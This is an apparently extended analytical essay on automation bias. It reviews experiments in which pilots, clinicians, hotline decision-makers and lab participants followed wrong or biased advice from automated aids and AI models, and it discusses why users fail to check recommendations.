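The poor suggestion seems to have misled some pilots, but the sample was tiny. Four of ten pilots chose the poor route with the automatic suggestion, compared with one of ten without any suggestion. If the automatic suggestion had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Layton and colleagues write that the design induced 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. Even if the gap is real, this overstates the effect, because it ignores the one in ten who chose that route without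 a suggestion. The best estimate is that the suggestion led an additional three pilots in ten to choose it.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on both the pilots and the dispatchers, and concludes that a recommendation can strongly influence people towards a poor decision if it comes early in their own evaluation of the problem. The recommendation can affect both how they assess the situation and how they compare the options.

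In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with an automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of detour rather than accepting the first route they saw, compared with five of those who drew their own routes and three of those who could ask for suggestions. Several produced the western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the eastern route without giving enough thought to the storms on either side of it. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

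The pilots looked at alternatives but judged them more strictly than the suggested route. Layton and colleagues therefore object to "overreliance" as an explanation, because it suggests that the pilots didn't look at alternatives. The word is accurate if it means only that they accepted wrong advice. Telling them to consider other routes would not have helped much, since they had already done so.

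The first case suggests how the tool changed pilots' thinking. Everyone went north around a storm, but 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to it. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes did the same, and six stayed farther away. To draw a route, a pilot had to choose each leg separately and, at one point, zoom in to decide where to turn south. The enlarged map showed how close the next leg would come to the storm, which led some pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a suggestion looked only at the national map, where the route seemed fine.

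Both choices were reasonable in the first case, so the suggestion did no harm there. Layton and colleagues admit they hadn't predicted the difference. They had expected automatic suggestions to make people think less about uncertainty, but they had overlooked the uncertainty in that forecast themselves.

Some pilots who drew their own routes without suggestions also chose poorly. In the second case, four of the ten pilots without suggestions went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, one pilot without suggestions flew so far east around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. He had picked each leg by looking at the nearest storms and never compared the whole route with a western one.

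The fourth case had no clearly correct answer. A northern route around a storm near Dallas saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving north. The computer recommended the northern route, and seven of the ten pilots who received its suggestion automatically chose it, compared with five in each of the other groups. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, which Layton and colleagues accept was a legitimate choice for someone who cared more about avoiding the storm than saving fuel.

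## Wrong advice from AI systems in medicine and emergency calls

Pilots with the status display in the icing experiment had to know the right recovery themselves, so the two displays differed in how much pilots needed to know as well as in wording. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) came closer to changing only the wording. They gave clinicians and members of the public advice from an AI model, worded as an instruction for some and as a warning for others.

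### The same advice as an instruction and as a flag

The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to decide whether to send medical help or the police. A violent man might hurt an ambulance crew, but the police might endanger a man who was no threat.

The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was a Muslim. Because the callers were invented, nobody can say for certain which decisions were right. But if participants send the police more often to African-American men in otherwise identical calls, some of those decisions must be wrong.

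One group of participants had no advice. The others saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The biased version was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and 2,000 short example sentences were enough to train it to do this. The unbiased version was equally likely to suggest the police whatever the man's race or religion.

Some participants read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The researchers had told everyone to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Under that rule, both messages imply the same action, and participants who believed the flag needed no further expertise to act on it. The experiment is therefore a strict test of the effect of wording.

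The table compares how readily people called the police on African-American men versus white men, and on Muslims versus men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The figures are odds ratios, so 1 means no disparity. For example, if clinicians called the police on 40% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police on about 51% of African-American men.

| | No advice | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
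|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for biased instructions are significantly above 1, and none of the others differs significantly from 1. Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a bias. Biased instructions made both groups biased, but biased flags apparently did not.

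I say "apparently" because Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, and a significant result in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. A rough test based on the published confidence intervals suggests that the wording made a difference for Muslim men, among both clinicians (p ≈ 0.03) and non-experts (p ≈ 0.003). For African-American men, the difference could more easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25 and p ≈ 0.07).

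The evidence on compliance is stronger. These odds ratios show how much more likely people were to call the police when the model suggested it:

| | Biased instructions | Biased flags | Unbiased instructions | Unbiased flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.82 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Non-experts | 3.82 | 0.99 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Clinicians followed biased instructions, but biased flags had no detectable effect on their decisions. By the same rough test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is well under one in a thousand.

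The drawback of flags was that people also followed the unbiased model less when it used them. Among clinicians the ratio fell from 2.74 to 1.57, and among non-experts it fell to 1.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from no influence. The unbiased model was the closest thing to good advice in this experiment, though it wasn't necessarily correct, since it could flag the wrong calls equally often for every race.

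A more hopeful reading is that clinicians could tell good flags from bad ones, since they followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. That is possible, but the flags may simply have had little effect, since the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is borderline (p ≈ 0.05 by the same rough test) and non-experts showed no clear sign of such a difference.

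The flags may have had less influence than the instructions partly because they appeared for only one of the two outcomes. When the model favoured medical help, people in the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it, while people in the flag groups saw no flag. Displaying "no sign of violence" on those calls would have made the comparison fairer.

People who saw the flag could also decide against calling the police without thinking the model was wrong. They could accept that there was a risk of violence, judge it to be small, and send an ambulance. Someone told "You should call for police help" can't disagree in this way, because the advice already includes a judgment that the risk is high enough to involve the police.

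The clinicians' results are probably more trustworthy than the non-experts'. Adam and colleagues recruited the non-experts through social media and university mailing lists, and discarded 2,347 duplicate responses from them, compared with 15 from clinicians. Both groups read short texts with no caller waiting, and the texts mentioned race and religion explicitly. The researchers accept that a name or an accent might have brought out prejudices that their summaries did not.

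### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Sending the police is not strictly a medical decision. Many other experiments have tested doctors on diagnosis and treatment, but they rarely compare an instruction with a description of the same case. They show how much harm wrong advice does, but not whether commands do more harm than status displays.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggested score was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026)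 reports that in a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

Newer studies make it easier to separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the cases. Cases that a program gets wrong are often hard for doctors too, so doctors would do worse on them even without seeing its answer. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Those two figures alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap the suggestions caused.

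Three studies also measured accuracy on the same cases without the AI:

- In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians put patients into categories of disease of the larynx, then saw the category an AI model had chosen and could change their minds.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them.
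- Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had clinicians treat patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI model scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from 0 to 100.

| | When the AI was right: without it → with it | When the AI was wrong: without it → with it |
|---|---|---|
| *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* | 55% → 70% | 39% → 30% |
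| Chanda and colleagues | 73% → 90% | 52% → 34% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | – | 62% → 50% |

The figures for Chanda and colleagues are calculated from the counts in their paper. Jabbour and colleagues' main results cover only the predictions that their procedure selected as likely to mislead, and about a ninth of those predictions were correct.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points in these studies. In the larynx study, clinicians who had seen the model's answers were right on 70% of the cases the model got right and 30% of the cases it got wrong. The advice accounts for about 23 points of that 40-point gap, because it raised accuracy by 15 points on the first group of cases and lowered it by 9 on the second. The other 17 points were already there before the clinicians saw the model's answers.

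In the two studies that reported results for both correct and incorrect AI advice, the advice still helped on average because the AI was right more often than not. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 57% in the larynx study. It rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, since physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

The doctors in the larynx study had little sense of which advice to reject. When their answer differed from the model's, they switched to the model's answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The physicians with CORA did better. They adopted 64% of its correct answers when their own were wrong, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) in which CORA contradicted it.

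Second thoughts alone explain very little of the harm, though people may change some answers whenever they get a second look. In the 473 cases where the physician and CORA were both right from the start, the physician switched to a wrong answer in only six. That is about 1%, compared with 35% when CORA disagreed.

CORA's citations appear to have made its mistakes more persuasive. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. But these judgments were not randomly assigned, and physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the sources more generously.

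Jabbour and colleagues' result bears most directly on the choice between displays because their AI was a status display, which left clinicians to choose the antibiotics, diuretics or steroids themselves. Wrong likelihoods still lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points and left treatment decisions only as accurate as a coin toss, since each decision was whether to give a drug. Accuracy would have fallen by about as much if clinicians had copied the AI on a quarter of the decisions and judged the rest as they would have done alone.

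The clinicians in that study always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop in accuracy. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy fell less among other clinicians who worked through the cases in the same order with an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions.

Wrong scores misled these clinicians, whereas biased flags had no detectable effect on the hotline decisions. The clinicians may have wanted more help. They are often unsure when they must tell pneumonia from heart failure using an X-ray and blood tests, while a hotline summary is short and anyone can form an opinion about it. The clinicians' AI also gave a score for every disease, and an explicit low score, which is harder to overlook than a missing flag, could lead a clinician to withhold a necessary treatment.

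### Language models that doctors could choose to consult

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could use the usual reference works and, like doctors in a hospital, could choose whether to consult a chatbot, in this case ChatGPT-4o, for recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

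Physicians given AI recommendations without errors named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose recommendations included planted errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a scoring scheme designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, so the first-choice diagnosis is probably easier to interpret.

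These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point gap becomes about 29 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong answer may have been even larger.

However, the trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap comes from the second group missing out on correct advice rather than being misled. Suppose physicians would diagnose the three cases correctly 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The trial would show a 30-point gap on those cases, but wrong advice would have caused only half of it. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the set-up with the newer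 ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, but both groups saw planted errors, so it measures how well a safeguard works.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor couldn't see, which let the researchers count the mistakes that doctors would have made anyway.

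Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The first figure alone would therefore exaggerate overreliance on the assistant, which by the best estimate caused 17 of the 56 errors per hundred such cases. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), so the study is compatible with anything from no harm to a good deal of it. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

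### How rare the harm can look

Some studies report far smaller numbers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted a wrong answer from the model in a way that met the strict definition of harm in only 0.2%.

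Those percentages count every observation, including those in which the model was right and couldn't have misled anyone. By this measure, a model that is wrong in 1% of cases can't cause harm in more than 1%, even if doctors always follow it. Even so, the lung trial compares well with the others. By the same measure, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's in 2.3% of decisions, and clinicians in the larynx study switched from a right category to the model's wrong one in 3%.

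To estimate how many patients an aid will harm, a hospital needs the share of all cases in which wrong advice leads a doctor into error. But that share is a poor guide to what a doctor will do when the aid is wrong, and it is the wrong measure for comparing display formats, because a more accurate model would lower it without making doctors any more careful.

Experience gives some protection, at least in reading images. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, wrong scores influenced the very experienced radiologists less than the others, although more than half of their readings were still incorrect. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. But in the hotline experiment, biased instructions swayed clinicians and the public about equally.

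Most of these aids supplied a diagnosis, which makes them status displays. But the participants usually had to name the disease, so they could copy the aid's diagnosis as their answer, using it as directly as a command. A doctor on a ward who was given the diagnosis "pneumonia" would still have to choose a treatment.

In an earlier study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested a clear command display. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors the doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug that an AI system recommended for patients with sepsis. The recommendations shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. Because doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, and the researchers defined no correct dose, the study shows that the command influenced prescriptions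 but not whether patients would have been better or worse off.

### Errors that remain after the aid is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023) found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that errors may continue after a hospital discovers a fault in an aid and switches it off.

Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made of dark and light cells. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and negative otherwise. (For half of the participants the colours were reversed.) A fictitious AI system labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light, which it always got wrong. The right answer was visible in the picture, and people without the AI misjudged only about 6% of these samples.

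The first experiment tested 169 psychology students. Those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The scores varied widely, which suggests that a minority who followed the label nearly every time probably made most of the errors.

The later experiments, with about 200 people each, added a stage without the AI. In the second experiment, people misjudged 35% of the misleading type while they had the AI and 18% after it had gone. People who had never had it misjudged 5% in the same stage. In the third experiment, everybody worked both with and without the AI, in different orders:

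| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% wrong | 33% wrong |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% wrong | 37% wrong |

The people who started with the AI hardly improved when they had to work without it. Those who started alone had shown they could do the task, but the wrong labels still misled them later. More than 80% of participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

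The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never labelled. Vicente and Matute included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI put an average of 3.7 out of five such samples in the category that matched its error, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't yet used it.

People may have stopped looking closely at the pictures and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels, such as "a fairly even mix counts as positive". The spread to evenly mixed samples fits the second explanation better, because inattentive people would have no particular reason to lean towards the AI's side. It is also hard to see why people who only needed time to readjust would still make a third of the possible errors over 40 further samples.

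Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour in the long term, but they tested participants without the AI straight after the aided stage. The participants were also not clinicians, and had learned the rule for the disease only a few minutes before the AI began to contradict it. Doctors who have spent years learning what pneumonia looks like may be less likely to pick up an AI's errors. Vicente (2025) reports the same pattern among 86 medical students, who made more errors on the misleading type both with the AI and afterwards, though again with an invented disease. Warnings may help, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people about possible mistakes reduced the bias they picked up.

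If the effect carries over to real clinics, a doctor's judgment becomes a less independent check on an aid the longer she uses it. The trials above would then miss part of the harm, because most count only the mistakes doctors make while they can see the wrong answer.

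## Why users do not check a recommendation

A user who receives wrong advice has several chances to catch the mistake. She notices the advice, decides whether to check it, looks at other evidence, weighs it against the advice, and chooses what to do. She can go wrong at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. For example, telling users to look at their instruments does not help those who already look at them without taking in the readings.

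Skipping a check isn't always a mistake, either. Checking takes time and effort, and most advice is right.

### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose a ship's officer can check "turn right 30 degrees" by plotting the other ship's course herself. Whether she should do so depends on the chance *e* that the advice is wrong, the chance *d* that a check would reveal the error, the loss *L* she would avoid by catching it, and the cost *C* of the check:

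Value of checking = *e* × *d* × *L* − *C*

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors (*d*), an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 (*L*), and making a check is equivalent to a loss of 10 (*C*). If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, which is less than 10, so it isn't worth making. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 16 and is worth making. The break-even error rate is *C*/(*dL*), or 12.5%.

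An officer who never checks an aid that is wrong 5% of the time will follow all its wrong recommendations, which costs her 500 over 100 recommendations. But checking every time would have cost 1,000 and saved only 400. An investigator who later studies one of the five bad turns will find that she could probably have caught the error, and may call her careless even though her policy was sound. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues make a similar point in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Someone who always follows an aid that is right more often than she is will sometimes count as misusing it, although she is doing the best she can.

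Failing to check a recommendation is bias when the check is worth making, given what the user could reasonably know. It is also bias if she checks and then gives the evidence too little weight. The officer might sensibly skip the check in open water but make it in a crowded channel, where an error would do more harm, or whenever the advice surprises her.

The formula leaves out cases where a check leads her to reject good advice. Suppose checking makes her reject 5% of correct recommendations, and each rejection also causes a loss of 100. If the aid is wrong 15% of the time, the formula gives a gain of 12 − 10 = 2 from checking. The average loss from these rejections is 0.85 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.25, so she would do better not to check. The officer and her employer may also see the loss differently, for instance if she fears blame for overruling the aid.

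### Deciding whether to check

When an aid gives no warning, the user has no advice to check, so she has to keep watching the instruments in case the aid has missed something. The flight experiment in Skitka's NASA report, also published in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), shows how readily people stop watching. Students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it did, even though the gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid and took little more than a glance to check.

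Students did better overall with the aid, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated their poor results with it as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
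| 12 events that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If every event matters equally, relying on the aid was better than having no aid. A student who matched the aided group on the first row and the unaided group on the second would have done better still, getting nearly 95 right. Students with the aid also don't seem to have made good use of the attention they saved on the gauges, since they were no better at their main job, which was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick.

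The students' failure to check looks more like bias than a sensible way to save effort, but they may have thought even a glance wasn't worth the trouble. They were participating for course credit and were in no danger of crashing, so a wrong response had little consequence for them.

Skitka also asked the 39 students in the aided group with usable data what they thought of the aid. Those who felt it let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it gave wrong directives more often followed fewer (−0.44), as the formula predicts for people with a higher estimate of *e*. The NASA report describes this second result in reverse, as if students who found the aid more reliable made fewer errors, but the measure was the estimated share of failures. The students answered after the flights, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit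 what they had done.

A second experiment in the same report tested ways of getting people to check. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs, and each one- or two-person crew faced six wrong directives. Crews who learned that they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Crews instructed that they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every directive nor having a second crew member made a difference.

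The lesson about errors may have worked because it raised students' estimate of how often the aid would be wrong, whereas an order to check does not change that estimate. The lesson was only partly effective, since the third group still followed 43% of the wrong directives. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Skitka's experiments show what people did, but not where they looked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined both in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their experiment, 56 engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and send the matching repair order. For three of the four groups, an aid named the cause.

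The readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. A student could confirm most diagnoses from two to four readings. The researchers had trained everyone to diagnose the faults without help, and had warned those with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check it.

The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 found the right cause.

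These students still checked the aid's diagnoses. When the aid diagnosed a fault correctly, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed. They skipped more steps when a check took more work, as the formula predicts. They completed 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system to rule out another cause.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who missed the error spent no longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who caught it spent longer, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit.

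Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked without seeing, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
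- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower.
- One had opened them all, remembered the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. He couldn't clearly explain why.

Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

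The students who misreported the flow may have read it correctly and then misremembered it, since they had just committed to a diagnosis that implied a normal flow. The reading times in the first experiment make this less likely, because someone who noticed the contradiction would probably have paused over it.

Checking without attention is a poor choice under any assumptions, because it still takes much of the effort *C* while the chance *d* of finding an error falls towards zero. People may check this way when they are told to check but don't expect to find anything, which would help explain why Skitka's instruction to verify had so little effect.

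How often people look at information without taking it in probably depends on the task. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with the same simulation, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had skipped part of the check.

Only one of the 11 was a clear case of weighing the evidence wrongly. But the capsule's readings flatly contradicted the diagnosis, so anyone who took them in had little to weigh. Interpreting a weather forecast or an X-ray takes more judgment. The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study, for example, knew about the western route and talked themselves out of it.

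### How advice tips the choice

Advice can sway users even when they examine the evidence carefully. Strickland and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this might happen and tested it on 24 people, who each made 2,400 decisions about pairs of aircraft on a simulated air traffic display. They had eight seconds to judge whether two aircraft would conflict, meaning pass within five nautical miles of each other. In half the trials, an aid that was right 90% of the time recommended "conflict" or "non-conflict".

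People were right on 94% of trials when the aid was right, compared with 89% on matching trials without it. When the aid was wrong, they were right on only 73%, significantly worse than on matching trials without it. They also took longer to decide.

The model treats a decision as a race between answers. Evidence for each answer builds up over time, and the person gives the first answer whose evidence reaches a threshold. Advice could make evidence build up faster for the recommended answer or more slowly for the other one. The table uses invented numbers for a pair of aircraft that really are in conflict, with a threshold of 12 units of evidence. The middle columns show how fast evidence builds up, in units per second.

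| | "Conflict" (right) | "Non-conflict" (wrong) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3 | 2 | Right after 4 seconds |
| Wrong advice speeds up the recommended answer | 3 | 4 | Wrong after 3 seconds |
| Wrong advice slows down the other answer | 1 | 2 | Wrong after 6 seconds |

Both kinds of influence can produce a wrong answer, but they differ for someone who never looks at the aircraft. Her evidence for both answers builds up at a speed of zero. If the advice adds 2 to the recommended answer, she will give it after six seconds without having looked. If the advice only subtracts from the other answer, neither will ever reach the threshold, and she has to look at the aircraft before she can decide. (In the full model, the speeds vary randomly from trial to trial, so the same pair of aircraft can lead to different answers.)

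Strickland and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices and response times. The results suggest that the advice worked by slowing down the answer that the aid disagreed with. If so, people did look at the aircraft but wrong advice still made them less accurate, and reminding them to look would not have helped.

The participants had good reason to check the recommendations. The experimenters paid them by results and set the penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation at nine times the penalty for rejecting a correct one. A participant who accepted all 600 recommendations in a block would have got 540 right and 60 wrong, and earned nothing (540 − 9 × 60 = 0). The participants didn't know the exact penalty, but the experimenters had told them it was substantially greater than the one for rejecting a correct recommendation. They also had only one task, with all the evidence in front of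 them. A later version of the model, fitted to data from people who sometimes had a second task, indicated that advice sped up the recommended answer and slowed down the other.

The influence of advice also depends on the aid's record. *Automated decision aids*, a follow-up using the same kind of air traffic task, found that an aid that was right 75% of the time affected people's choices less than one that was right 95% of the time. It is sensible to give less weight to a less reliable aid, but the result doesn't show that people adjusted by the right amount.

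People are sometimes more cautious with advice from a machine than with advice from a person. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) reports two experiments in which people looked for fractures in X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human. They took longer when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and a model of the same family indicated that they wanted more evidence before answering.

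### Complacency and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, brought together research on complacency, in which people supervising an automatic system watch it too little to notice when it fails, and research on automation bias in the use of decision aids. They argued that the two overlap because both depend largely on attention. Users shift attention from the automated task to something else, and how much they shift depends on the user, the situation and the system.

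Each time a user skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to skip the next one. Some of this is reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance of failure after *n* successes and no failures at 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 14% after five correct recommendations and 4.5% after twenty. With the figures in the earlier example, a check is worth making after five (an expected loss of 11.4 without the check, against 10 for making it) but not after twenty (3.6 against 10). For a long time, a user will not be able to tell an aid that fails once in a thousand cases from one that never fails.

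The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives this account mixed support. Seeing the aid fail clearly affected how students used it. At the end, nine of the 44 students who had not yet seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start. In the longer sessions, when the aid diagnosed a fault correctly, students who had seen it fail checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others checked 92.0%.

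A longer run of successes had no clear effect. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. If anything, this suggests less complacency after a longer run, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. All the students had practised with an aid that was always right, so even the first group had seen more than five successes.

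Calling a user complacent requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Manzey and colleagues used the number of readings a student needed to be certain of the diagnosis. The formula sets a lower standard, because certainty is often not worth the extra checking. A student who opens 92% of the readings needed for certainty might be complacent, or might be checking about the right amount.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not get rid of complacency. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which automation bias persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs.

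An expert can check a recommendation faster than a novice and is more likely to recognise an error, so checking is more worthwhile for her. But she has also seen the aid be right many more times, so she expects fewer errors. Her expertise can also improve a check only if she gives it her full attention. This explanation is fairly consistent with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong scores.

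### Workload, time pressure and lack of sleep

When a user is busy, checking a recommendation takes time away from her other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the user's attention. Time pressure also makes a check less likely to succeed, because she may have to stop before she learns anything from it.

Reducing the workload doesn't necessarily make people check more. In the first capsule experiment, the aid for one group also carried out the whole repair once the student approved its diagnosis. Students in this group reported the largest drop in workload and issued the correct repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other aided groups. They also skipped more of the steps needed to check the most complex faults. They mostly opened the readings but left out the adjustments to the system. They never had to make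 such adjustments during a repair, so they may have got out of the habit.

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues on nearly the same task found the opposite. Their most automated aid carried out its plan unless the user vetoed it within a fixed time, and people with this aid spent longer checking than people who had to carry out the steps themselves. Users could not shorten the wait by approving the plan early, so checking caused almost no delay. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make this result hard to interpret, but it suggests that a designer could encourage checking by giving users a period in which they have nothing more useful to do.

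In a night-time version of the capsule experiment, people checked more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer on each check. The aid gave one wrong diagnosis, which half of the students met by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 who met it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

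The students probably knew that they were tired and took more care to compensate, but they reported more effort and responded more slowly to a secondary task. A tired doctor with six patients waiting may not be able to make that extra effort. The students also knew they could sleep when the session ended, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are short of sleep for weeks.

### Why a command may invite less checking

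An officer who reads "closest approach 150 metres, in six minutes" has to picture where each ship is heading before she can choose a turn. While doing so, she may notice that the other ship looks much farther away than the display implies. An officer who reads "turn right 30 degrees" can turn the wheel without picturing any of this, so she has less chance of noticing such a mismatch by accident.

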